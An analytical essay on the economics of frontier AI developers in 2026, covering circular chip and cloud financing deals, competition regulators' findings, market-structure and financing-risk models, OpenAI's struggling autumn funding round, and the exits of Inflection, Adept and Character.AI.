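Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is more directly circular. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of rent for Broadcom's chips by issuing notes to Broadcom. Anthropic receives no cash for the notes and owes 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent paid this way would grow to $1.56 billion after five years. Broadcom gets the sale immediately but bears the risk that Anthropic won't repay the notes.

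### Inflated demand or ordinary credit?

Critics say these deals make demand for AI look larger than it is. Suppose a cloud company buys $5 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends the $5 billion on computing that costs the cloud company $3 billion to provide. The cloud company reports $5 billion of revenue, all of it money it had invested in the developer. Overall, it has paid out $3 billion more than it took in, and it holds the shares in exchange. That is a good deal if the shares are worth $5 billion, but a $3 billion loss if they turn out to be worthless.

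*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a working paper on competition in AI, compares this with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Equipment makers lent telephone and internet companies billions of dollars, which the companies spent on the makers' equipment. When these customers failed, the loans went bad, and it became clear that many of the sales would never have happened without the lending.

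The paper argues that an AI bust would do more lasting damage to competition than the telecoms bust did. New companies could buy telecoms networks cheaply after that crash because the equipment lasted for decades. AI chips have a useful life of only one to three years, although their owners spread the cost over five or six, so new developers would inherit little from a crash. The shortest of those estimates look too pessimistic given the events of 2026, when Anthropic was willing to pay a high rent for Colossus 1, which xAI had begun filling with chips in 2024. That was during a shortage, though, and old chips might be worth much less in a glut. The paper also called it increasingly implausible that more compute would keep producing much better models, but the past year's progress contradicts that.

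Defenders reply that suppliers have always given credit to customers. The economists Mitchell Petersen and Raghuram Rajan explained in *Trade Credit* (1997) why a supplier may be a better lender than a bank. The supplier learns about the buyer's business from its orders, can stop deliveries if the buyer does not pay, and can resell goods it takes back. A cloud company likewise sees how much computing the developer uses, can withdraw access, and can offer the chips to other customers. The shares differ from ordinary credit because the developer never has to repay them.

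The best evidence for this reply is that customers are paying for the output. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so customers' payments more than covered that spending. Some of those customers are the cloud companies themselves, but sales through cloud marketplaces are mostly to other businesses, and the cloud company only handles the payment.

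OpenAI's accounts support the critics more. Its third-quarter revenue and operating loss imply costs of about $23.5 billion, and customers' payments covered less than half of that. Part of the loss may come from non-cash costs, such as shares given to employees. But investors still pay for much of what OpenAI buys, and Amazon and Nvidia provided most of its last large funding round.

Both companies have also committed to buy far more compute than their current revenue could cover. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts the maximum value of signed compute contracts at $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. That is about 15 years of revenue for OpenAI at its September rate and eight years for Anthropic at its October rate. Anthropic's past purchases look like real demand, but suppliers' future sales to both companies depend on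 growth that has not happened yet.

Outsiders can't easily trace the money that moves between AI developers and their partners. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and data centre hosts. Both sides named each other in only four of them. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

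### What competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied three of these partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It used its legal power to demand documents from all five companies, and its staff published the report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* in January 2025.

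The staff found that the cloud companies had received large equity stakes, rights to a share of the developers' revenue, and some rights to be consulted, to influence decisions or to limit the developers' dealings with others. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. In return, they got money, discounted computing and access to customers.

FTC staff were concerned that rivals might find it harder to get computing power and engineers, that the developers might find it harder to change suppliers, and that the cloud companies might learn technical and commercial secrets. The report did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. All five commissioners voted to publish it, although two dissented from part of it.

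Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the same three partnerships and decided that it could not investigate any of them as a merger. In September 2024 it found that Anthropic's British business was too small for the Amazon deal to qualify. That November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control. These decisions applied legal thresholds and did not assess whether the partnerships harm competition or inflate demand.

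The developers have since become less dependent on any single supplier. OpenAI now buys from Oracle and Amazon as well as Microsoft, and Anthropic buys from all three of the largest cloud companies. This makes it easier to change suppliers, but it also means the same few companies own parts of both leading independent developers. Their voting power at Anthropic is limited. The holders of its non-voting shares are mainly "strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a company that the founders own has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Investors without votes can still refuse to provide more money or chips.

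### Why a growing market may have room for only a few leaders

Markets that grow as fast as AI often don't attract more and more competitors, for reasons the economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money a company can't recover if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs are the same for everyone, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. Others are endogenous, meaning that each company chooses how much to spend, and spending more makes its product more attractive. Sutton's main examples are research and advertising.

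In a simple version of the model, customers spend S in total, N equally good companies share the market, and each earns S/N² before its sunk cost. If the sunk cost is a fixed amount F, companies enter until that profit only just covers it:

N = √(S / F)

A market a hundred times larger then supports ten times as many companies. If companies choose their spending instead, each has a reason to spend more as the market grows, because a better product wins more sales. Let β be the percentage increase in cost needed to improve quality by 1 percent. The number of companies then satisfies

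(N − 1)² / N = β / 2

Market size cancels out of the equation. With β at 4, N is about 3.7, so the market has room for three companies. Each spends about 7.4 percent of total customer spending.

| Total customer spending | Companies, if each must spend $1 billion | Companies, if each chooses its spending | Spending per company in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | 4 | 3 | $1.2 billion |
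| $100 billion | 10 | 3 | $7.4 billion |
| $1,600 billion | 40 | 3 | $119 billion |

The value of β is illustrative, but the pattern resembles what has happened. Anthropic and its rivals have kept raising their spending, and the number of developers at the frontier has stayed at about three. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenRouter's buyers respond strongly to capability, so spending on quality wins customers.

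The theory fits some parts of the market better than others. In the model with three companies, a product less than half as good as its rivals sells nothing. Yet developers of cheaper open-weight models keep finding customers, and frontier versions hold their market share much longer in translation than in programming. Sutton addressed this in a later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998). If customers want different things, a company that spends heavily on one product takes few customers from its rivals, so more companies can survive. The model also assumes that every company funds all of its own quality improvements. AI developers can copy part of a leader's progress at lower cost, which helps followers and gives companies less reason to lead.

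### How a rich rival can outlast a poorer one

Sutton's theory suggests how many companies survive but not which ones. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that high fixed costs favour firms that can finance large projects internally or reserve capacity years ahead. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, a 1990 paper by Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein, explains more precisely why relying on investors is a weakness.

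In their model, a company needs money from an investor in each of two periods, while its rival has plenty of cash. The investor can't verify what the company earned in the first period, so the company could report low earnings and keep the money. To prevent this, the investor promises more funding only if the company repays enough. This gives the company a reason to be honest, but it also gives the rival a way to drive the company out. The rival can cut its prices or spend more on its product to reduce the company's earnings, so that the company can't repay enough and loses its funding.

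This pays for the rival if

(b_good − b_bad) × Δp × G > c

where b_good and b_bad are the chances that the investor provides more money after a good and a bad year, Δp is how much the rival's actions raise the chance of a bad year, G is what the rival gains if the company closes, and c is what those actions cost. Suppose the rival would gain $10 billion, and by spending $2 billion it can raise the chance of a bad year from 30 to 60 percent. If the investor always continues after a good year and never after a bad one, the expected gain is $3 billion and the attack pays. If the investor also continues after half of all bad years, the gain is $1.5 billion and it does not. Patient investors therefore protect a company from its rivals, but they have less power to make it repay them.

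OpenAI is the most exposed to outside investors because it needs new money regularly. Landymore reports that investors in its latest round complained about how fast it was spending and how little they could see of its finances. Anthropic is safer because it already holds years of funding and now has to publish its accounts, but some of the money its suppliers have promised depends on good results. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue targets, according to Rijo. If Google's own models took enough customers from Anthropic, Google might have to pay Anthropic less.

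Google would also lose from such an attack. Its stake in Anthropic was worth more than $200 billion in early December, so each 1 percent fall in Anthropic's market value would reduce the stake's value by more than $2 billion. If Anthropic failed, Google would also lose a large buyer of its chips and cloud services. The rival in Bolton and Scharfstein's model has no such ties to its target. Google has no comparable stake in OpenAI, so the theory applies more directly to OpenAI.

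There is little sign that any developer has tried to drive out a rival by cutting prices. On OpenRouter, frontier versions lose share mainly to better models, which developers have good reason to build whether or not their rivals run out of money. But losing share to a better model can hurt a company that needs investors as much as a rival's price cuts would. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged that the company's growth slowed in the first half of 2026. Google could have absorbed a similar slowdown without raising money from investors.

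### Does a rich parent guarantee a place at the frontier?

Money from a parent company is not enough to put an AI developer among the leaders. Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers when it released them in April 2025. Two months later, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Meta also offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but it still trailed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in late 2026.

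xAI's case is more telling, because it shows a developer behind the leaders with computing power to spare. SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic instead of keeping it for Grok. It may have judged that the rent was worth more than the models xAI could have built there, or that xAI had enough capacity elsewhere. Either way, a shortage of chips does not explain why Grok was behind.

Amazon and Microsoft also make their own models and could afford to match any developer's spending on them. Both have instead put billions into OpenAI and Anthropic and sell those companies' models to their own customers. Of five very rich companies that develop general-purpose models, only Google is among the leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI reached that group without a parent company.

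A parent company's money lets an AI developer keep trying after a weak release. Google's first public answer to ChatGPT, a chatbot called Bard, got a poor reception in early 2023, and Google needed several generations of models to catch up. During that time, it never had to convince a new investor that the next model would be better. Meta can now likewise use its advertising profits to fund further attempts for as long as Zuckerberg wants to make them.

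## How a funding drought begins and whom it reaches

A developer without a rich parent company has to keep returning to investors, who may turn it down for reasons that have little to do with its own work. In a funding drought, even developers whose prospects have not worsened cannot raise the sums they planned on terms they would accept. By contrast, when a single company fails to persuade investors, its competitors can still raise money.

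Valuations can also fall without a drought. If investors lower their forecasts for AI companies, a developer that accepts the lower valuation still gets the money it needs, but it has to sell a larger stake.

| Sign | One company's failure | Correction in price | Drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar developers | Raise what they planned | Raise it at lower valuations | Fall short too |
| A lower asking price | Helps little if investors distrust the company | Fills the round | Does not fill the round |
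| What came before | Bad news about the company | A fall in comparable listed shares | A general loss of cash or confidence among investors |
| Terms | Worse for this company only | Mostly unchanged | Stronger protections for investors in many rounds |

A developer's prospects are the hardest part for outsiders to judge. They depend partly on how much compute it can buy next year, so investors who expect it to run short of money also have good reason to expect worse models and fewer customers.

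### Why a sound company can lose its funding

Investors usually fund a young company one stage at a time, so that they can stop early if the results are bad. But an investment in one stage is worth much less if nobody funds the next, so each investor has to guess whether others will.

*Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) models financing risk, the risk that later investors refuse to fund a company even though its project, if fully funded, would be worth as much as before. Venture investors have good reason to fear this, since funding fell steeply in 2001 and again in 2008. In October 2008 Douglas Leone, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, wrote to a colleague that any company without at least a year of cash was in trouble.

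The company in the model needs the same sum every period. In each period it may find a buyer, fail, or need another round of money. Everyone can see whether funding conditions are good or bad, and buyers pay less in bad conditions because the company has nowhere else to go. If other investors stay out whenever conditions are bad, the project's value after costs is

G = [a(θV₁ + (1 − θ)V₀) − x(1 + r)] / (1 + r − θc)

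in good conditions, and

B = [a((1 − φ)V₁ + φV₀) + (1 − φ)cG] / (1 + r) − x

in bad ones. The values below come from one of the economists' own illustrations.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x | Money needed each period | 100 |
| a | Chance of finding a buyer in a period | 50% |
| c | Chance of needing another round (the remaining 20% is failure) | 30% |
| V₁, V₀ | Sale price in good and bad conditions | 300, 100 |
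| θ | Chance that good conditions last another period | 80% |
| φ | Chance that bad conditions last another period | 80% |
| r | Return investors require | 10% |

If funding were certain, this project would be worth 50. When funding conditions are good but may turn bad, it is worth 23, and investors still fund it. When conditions are bad, it is worth −35, and investors refuse to fund it. The technology and the odds of success are the same in all three cases.

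The refusal to fund is self-fulfilling. If every investor expected funding to continue, buyers would have to pay 300 in all conditions, the project would be worth 50, and investors would be right to fund it. Expecting funding to stop is just as consistent, because a company that nobody will fund sells for less.

Fear about the next round produces this result only if bad funding conditions also reduce the return on today's investment. Otherwise, an investor should fund any stage that is a good bet by itself, even if nobody funds the next one. In the model, bad conditions reduce that return by lowering the sale price, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that nervous employees could also leave or customers could delay purchases. Both seem plausible for an AI developer, whose staff hold its shares and whose business customers can switch to a rival.

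### Whom it reaches first

In the model, investors always fund some companies, never fund others, and fund the rest only in good times. With the values above, a project that costs less than about 67 per period always gets funding, one that costs more than about 118 never does, and one in between loses its funding when conditions worsen. Expensive stages therefore put a company at risk. The economists say this fits with investors worrying more about financing risk in biotechnology and clean energy than in consumer internet companies. Frontier AI costs far more per stage than any of these.

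A somewhat richer backer does not solve the problem. An investor with enough money for two rounds would still refuse to fund the second in bad conditions, because it would lose money. The investor knows this in advance, so having the extra money does not make the first round more attractive. Only a backer rich enough never to need other investors is immune, which takes assets equal to the company's funding needs per period divided by the required return. For a company that needs $5 million each period, at a required return of 10 percent, this is $50 million.

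OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year, so by the same arithmetic its backer would need $450 billion of assets set aside for it. No venture fund is close to that size. Alphabet could support spending on that scale for Google's models.

Investors could commit to several rounds of funding in advance, but they would lose the right to stop after bad results. That right matters most for highly experimental projects, so these are the hardest to protect from a funding drought. The model concerns young companies that cannot cover their costs with revenue, and it does not explain why funding conditions worsen. It applies better to a new laboratory than to Anthropic, whose revenue covers most of its costs. OpenAI is somewhere between the two.

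*Investment cycles and startup innovation* (2013) tested whether easy money changes which companies investors choose. It followed 12,285 US start-ups that received their first early-stage investment between 1985 and 2004, and tracked them through the end of 2010. About 27 percent went bankrupt. Start-ups first funded in hot markets, when investors were funding many companies, went bankrupt more often. But those that went public were worth more on their first day of trading. Hot-market start-ups also produced more patents, and later inventors cited those patents more often.

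To test whether the money encouraged riskier bets or good technology attracted the money, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the sums that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, but their backers often put money into venture funds at the same time, so these sums reflect extra cash that has little to do with new inventions. The pattern held and was especially strong among the most experienced investors. When money becomes scarce, then, unusual projects should lose funding before safe ones.

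### How the supply of money moves prices

In *Money Chasing Deals?* (2000), Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner compared the prices of more than 4,000 venture investments from 1987 to 1995 with the amount of money that had recently flowed into venture funds. After adjusting for differences between companies and the level of the stock market, they found that when inflows doubled, valuations rose by 7 to 21 percent, depending on the method. Companies funded at higher valuations were no more likely to succeed, which suggests that the funds were competing for a limited number of attractive deals.

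If the effect is equally strong in reverse, halving the inflow would lower valuations by about 7 to 17 percent. The shortage of money would affect a developer much more than the lower price. A developer can make up for a lower price by selling a slightly larger stake, but if it needs $30 billion and can raise only $15 billion, it has to change its plans.

A fall in the stock market can reduce funding for AI developers. It leaves funds' backers with less to invest and makes it more expensive for the suppliers that finance developers to raise money themselves. The suppliers' financing costs matter most to OpenAI, because suppliers provided most of the money in its March round.

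### OpenAI's autumn round

OpenAI began its next round while AI shares were still close to their peak. Investors from the United Arab Emirates approached the company in September, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round*. The money was meant to fund OpenAI until its stock market listing, although many had expected the March round to last until then. According to press reports, the company sought $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, though two investors recalled an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the higher figure originated in a media report, not with the company.

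| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's round | AI and chip shares |
|---|---|---|
| Late September | $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion | Close to their peak |
| October 22 | $30 billion at $1.25 trillion | Below the October 6 record |
| October 30 | About $20 billion at $1.25 trillion | Nasdaq Composite 7.8% below its record |
| November 6 | About $11 billion paid in | Nvidia down 21.4% in a month |
| November 20 | Up to $9 billion still to raise | Nasdaq down 17.9% and Nvidia 47.5% since October 6 |
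| December 1 | About $11 billion, with the deadline extended | Partly recovered |

Early in this sequence, an October 8 report put OpenAI's yearly revenue rate near $50 billion instead of $70 billion. Landymore writes that OpenAI had given investors the higher figure a month earlier, though investors may have produced it themselves. Either way, anyone considering the round had to rethink the price, and two weeks later OpenAI was asking for a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

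The general fall in share prices worsened at the end of the month. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell 12 percent on October 29 after it published its results, and that the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.9 percent the next day. October 30 was also OpenAI's deadline for investors to commit. Some had reduced their commitments as shares fell, and the company lowered its target by a third.

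The largest backers were likely to be Emirati investors such as the state-backed fund MGX. As in earlier rounds, some of the money came with a business deal, in this case an option for OpenAI to lease new computing capacity in the region. Founders Fund, Coatue, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, none of which sells compute, also planned to invest.

Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* that investors, including SoftBank and MGX, had paid in about $11 billion by November 6, or 37 percent of the original goal. Friar confirmed that $1.25 trillion was the pre-money valuation, so the first payment bought less than 1 percent of the company. Despite the shortfall, that valuation was about 47 percent above the post-money valuation seven months earlier, in March.

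*OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) shows a November 12 post, relaying CNBC, that gave a higher total. On December 1, the *Financial Times* still put the total at about $11 billion. The larger figure may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid. By then, OpenAI had given investors more time to commit, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). One financial adviser said that none of their wealthy clients wanted to invest and that existing backers had faced "lots of arm twisting".

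OpenAI has meanwhile pushed back its listing. It filed confidentially with the US regulator in June, and many expected it to list in 2026. In August Friar told employees that it would be a public company in 2027. If Anthropic went first, she said, "That's OK, we are running our own race," as Tangermann (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*. Within a month Sam Altman had called a 2026 listing "ill-advised". The *Financial Times* now expects the listing in the first half of 2027.

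### The market around it

Share prices kept falling after OpenAI received its first payment. The Nasdaq had already dropped 5.5 percent on November 5, according to The Next Web, and fell further until about November 20. Investors worried about how much AI companies were spending, and about stricter regulation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. By December 4 the index had recovered to 24,187, according to the news agency Xinhua, slightly below its close on November 5.

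Nvidia's share price fell partly because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, news that 24/7 Wall St. was covering by November 12. The fall therefore exaggerates how far investors had turned against AI in general. The index understates it, because it includes many companies that have little to do with AI.

Large sums still reached other developers during these weeks. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing on November 18 and 19, close to the bottom of the market. Faisal puts the total above $100 billion, probably by including the $26 billion from Anthropic's suppliers. Oracle completed its $20 billion sale of shares and bonds the same month.

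New laboratories raised money too. Mirendil, Discovery Loop, Flapping Airplanes and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, each had a round of $1 billion or more in late 2026. By Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's reasoning, experimental companies like these should lose their funding first.

Their success is limited evidence for two reasons. First, investors often settle the terms of a private round weeks before it is announced, so a round announced in autumn may reflect their views in the summer. Second, a billion dollars can cover a small laboratory's costs for years, and investors who fear that others will withdraw may prefer to provide that much at once. They cannot fund a developer that spends as fast as OpenAI so far in advance. Whether these laboratories can raise a second large round will be better evidence.

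### Drought or correction?

The autumn of 2026 was a price correction rather than a general drought, as Anthropic's listing alone shows. Anthropic sought more money than any other developer and raised more than it sought, but at a valuation much lower than the $2 trillion its investors had discussed in August.

OpenAI's case is harder to classify. Its valuation fell 11 percent from the first reported figure, but by December it had received 63 percent less money than its goal. In a simple correction, investors would have filled the round at the lower price.

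One explanation is that the price was still too high. At $1.25 trillion, investors would pay 25 times OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, compared with 18 times for Anthropic at its offer price. If OpenAI's sales through cloud companies were counted in full, as Anthropic's are, its revenue rate would be $70 billion and its multiple would also be about 18. But OpenAI was losing more than $10 billion a quarter while Anthropic was close to breaking even, so OpenAI was still more expensive at the same multiple.

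OpenAI's faster growth counted in its favour. Friar said that its business grew 70 percent in the third quarter. She gave no dollar figures, but the claim is plausible. If the rate was nearly $50 billion at the end of September, growth of 70 percent implies about $29 billion at the end of June. That is a little above March's $24 billion, which fits the company's slow first half of the year. Its prospects had improved since the spring but were worse than investors had believed in August.

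The timing also hurt OpenAI, which had set its $1.25 trillion price by October 22, before the market fell much further over the next month. Anyone who committed in late November paid an October price for shares they could not easily sell before 2027, when they could instead buy Anthropic's shares and sell them the next day. OpenAI had wanted to finish its round before Anthropic listed because the two companies draw on similar investors. Landymore reports that one investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was the "biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO".

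A further price cut would have diluted OpenAI's existing shareholders only slightly more. Raising $20 billion means selling 1.6 percent of the company at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 2.0 percent at $1 trillion. OpenAI may have resisted because a lower valuation would become the starting point for its listing, when it will probably sell far more shares. If so, the shortfall was partly the company's choice. If the round would not have filled at $1 trillion either, the problem was trust. Investors did complain about how little they could see of OpenAI's finances, which a lower share price would not change.

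The best reading of the autumn's events is a price correction that hit OpenAI hardest, because it needed the most private money and investors already had doubts about it. If investors had stopped giving very large sums to all unlisted developers, "selective drought" would be a fair name. But only OpenAI was asking for such a sum, so we can't tell whether the market had closed or one company was in difficulty. Small data centre companies may have been closer to a true drought, if Elon Musk was right in October that lenders had almost stopped financing them.

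### What tests for a bubble can establish

An investor told the *Financial Times* in December that the "air has come out of the bubble". Economists use "bubble" more narrowly, to mean the part of an asset's price that expected future cash flows cannot justify. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reviews the main ways of detecting a bubble and considers how they might apply to AI. It includes no tests of its own, and its evidence ends in May 2026, before the market fell.

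| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the price with an estimate of value | How far the price exceeds a stated forecast | Whether the forecast is right |
| Look for explosive growth in prices | When prices began to rise at an accelerating rate | Whether earnings justified the rise |
| Look for acceleration with ever faster swings | A pattern that has preceded some crashes | A reliable date, since small changes in the data alter the result |
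| Measure hype in news and company statements | Whether attention is growing faster than earnings | Whether the attention reflects real progress |
| Check whether investment pays for itself | How much revenue new data centres need | How long the equipment will stay useful |

The first test subtracts the logarithm of estimated value from the logarithm of the price. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions, which weakens the test. An analyst who raises the discount rate in Peterson's model by one percentage point finds a larger "bubble" at Anthropic without any new facts. Wang and Chen call this a joint test because a strange result may mean that either the price or the analyst's model is wrong.

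Tests for explosive growth avoid forecasts. In a simple version, economists estimate

change in price = α + β × previous price + other terms

and look for a β above zero, which means that prices rise faster the higher they already are. But a company's revenue can behave in the same way. Anthropic's did in the spring of 2026, so the steep rise in its valuation was weak evidence of a bubble. The method also needs a long series of prices. It can work for Nvidia, whose shares trade every day, but a private developer sets a new price only every few months.

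The economists Wang and Chen concluded that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. They placed the greater risk in private developers, applications with thin profits and speculative data centres, and thought the leading chip makers were better supported by their profits. But in the autumn Nvidia lost almost half its value by November 20, while investors in Anthropic's listing paid far more than those in its May round. A fall in price can reflect new information as well as an old mistake, so this does not refute Wang and Chen, but it is a reason not to treat current profits as protection.

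A bubble does not have to end in a crash, either. Earnings can grow until they justify the price, and a market can look dangerous for years before anything happens. Earlier research cited by Wang and Chen found that steep rises in an industry's share prices made a crash more likely but did not reliably predict poor average returns.

The payback test is the most useful for judging whether funding can last, because it asks what customers must eventually pay:

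yearly AI revenue ≥ investment / useful life + running costs + r × capital

Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model that implies about $765 billion of AI investment in 2026. Recovering that investment would take $153 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years, or $255 billion a year if it lasts three, on top of running costs and investors' returns. The $102 billion difference overstates the effect of a shorter equipment life, since buildings and power lines outlast chips, but it is more than three quarters of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue at their autumn rates.

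## What developers do when they cannot raise enough, and who is left

OpenAI could carry on after its disappointing autumn round because investors had committed $122 billion to it in March. Developers without such commitments have to change their plans when a round disappoints, and each way of doing so means giving something up.

| Response | Effect on cash | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
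| Cutting research or staff | Lowers costs | Part of its next model |
| Specialising | Avoids the cost of training general models | Customers who want a general model |
| Licensing its technology and letting its leaders join a larger company | Brings in one large payment | The people who built its models |
| Merging with a richer company | Gives it a share of the parent's money | Its independence |
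| Bankruptcy | Holds off creditors while it looks for a buyer | Most or all of its owners' investment |

Most of the well-known exits happened while money was plentiful. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) revisited 14 start-ups that had led the field in early 2024. Two years later, nine of them had stalled, judging by their valuations. Among the ten that had raised the most, three had little left after going bankrupt, shrinking, or losing their key people to a larger company. Yet AI companies raised more than $200 billion in 2025, half of all technology funding, so the explanation for these declines has to lie with these developers in particular.

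A developer left for lack of money if it had something customers wanted and still could not pay to continue. If customers had already shown little interest, the cause was a weak product, and investors were only reacting to it. These causes are hard to separate at the frontier, where a developer often needs the money before it can build the product.

### Inflection had money but few users

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. Inflection released its chatbot, Pi, in May 2023. According to *Microsoft Taps Inflection AI Co-Founders to Run Microsoft AI* (2024), Microsoft led a $1.3 billion funding round for Inflection less than a year before it hired the founders away.

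On March 19, 2024, Suleyman became head of a new Microsoft division for consumer AI, and almost all of Inflection's staff went with him. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the price of the deal at $650 million. Microsoft got a licence to Inflection's technology and a promise that Inflection and its owners would not sue over the hiring. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the payment was needed to make Inflection's investors whole.

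The payment was half of what Inflection had raised in its last round. If it was enough to repay the investors, Inflection must have had a lot of money left or received part of the round in some form other than cash. Either way, the company does not appear to have run out of money.

Inflection's trouble was a lack of users. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed its deal with Microsoft. *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (CMA, 2024) found that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was broadly as intelligent and accurate as many rivals. But Pi had a very small share of British visits to chatbots and, unlike many competitors, had not managed to increase or retain its users. Inflection had also begun offering its models to businesses, but none of the potential customers the CMA heard from could name a feature that made these models more attractive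 than those of established suppliers.

Microsoft and Inflection both had an interest in making Inflection look weak, because that helped get the deal cleared. However, the authority also read internal documents and questioned competitors, and its conclusion fits the usage figures.

By the summer of 2023, Anthropic and Inflection had each raised about $1.5 billion. Anthropic found business customers for Claude and went on to raise far more. What was left of Inflection turned to building custom models for companies, according to Maginative's *Inflection AI Pivots as CEO Mustafa Suleyman Joins Microsoft*. Since the two had raised similar sums, money alone can't explain why Anthropic reached the top while Inflection left the frontier within a year.

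### Adept had no product to sell

Adept was building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, and training its own general models to run them. It had raised more than $410 million at a valuation above $1 billion when Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and several other founders in June 2024 (Bensinger, 2024, *Amazon nabs SF startup Adept's cofounders to bolster AI efforts*). Amazon also licensed some of Adept's technology.

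Albergotti (2024) reports in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* that, under the deal, Adept would receive about $25 million and keep about a third of its employees. Its investors would get back the $414 million they had put in, although the company's ownership did not change.

Adept blamed the cost of general models for its decision to work only on agents, using the models it already had. It said that continuing with both models and agents would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", according to AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Adept Execs* (2024).

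That explanation flatters the company, but the figures support it. With a single frontier training run costing at least $100 million, not counting experiments, Adept's $414 million could not have lasted long.

Adept also had little to show new investors. *Amazon Onboards Adept* notes that the company had planned to release a full version of its agent that year, and that it had tried to sell itself to several companies, including Meta. Lack of money was a more direct cause here than at Inflection. Still, a developer with paying customers might have persuaded someone to fund its next model, and Adept never reached that stage.

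### Character.AI from the Google deal to the auction

Character.AI lets people chat with fictional characters. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded it in November 2021 after leaving Google. In 2023 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion and discussed another round that would have valued it at $5 billion. Before Character.AI made its deal with Google, Huang reported that larger rivals had begun to enter its market and that its head start was shrinking.

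In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion for a licence to Character.AI's then-current models, and hired back both founders and about 30 researchers. The Edge Malaysia (2024) reported that existing investors would sell their shares at a $2.5 billion valuation. The investors did well, but the company did not keep the money. EM360Tech explains that it used Google's payment to buy them out and then gave the ownership to its employees.

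Character.AI was spending $13.8 million a month on compute that year, so the $2.7 billion Google paid would have covered its compute for about 16 years. But Google was paying for the researchers and the technology, and the remaining business had lost both its best-known people and the investors who might have funded it again.

Character.AI also stopped training its own large models, explaining in a statement that many more ready-made models had become available (quoted in Willison, 2024). Two months later, its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, said that competing had become "insanely expensive" and that frontier training was "difficult to finance on even a very large start-up budget" (Lazzaro, 2024). OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round the same day. Both reasons are believable, since free models made training less useful to Character.AI just as its rivals' spending made it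 more expensive.

Specialising did not save Character.AI. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports what the company's last chief executive, Colin Adams, told the bankruptcy court. The company moved its chatbots to cheaper chips, adapted open-weight models and cut staff. Compute costs fell to $10 million a month in 2025 and to an average of $7 million in the first eight months of 2026, about half the 2024 level. The company also added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026.

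Even so, monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million, while compute and salaries together cost about $9.5 million a month in 2026. By August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reports in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Families had sued Character.ai, alleging that its chatbots had led their children to harm or kill themselves. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company also told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without the lawsuits. With no legal costs and peak revenue every month, it would still have lost more than $4 million a month in 2026.

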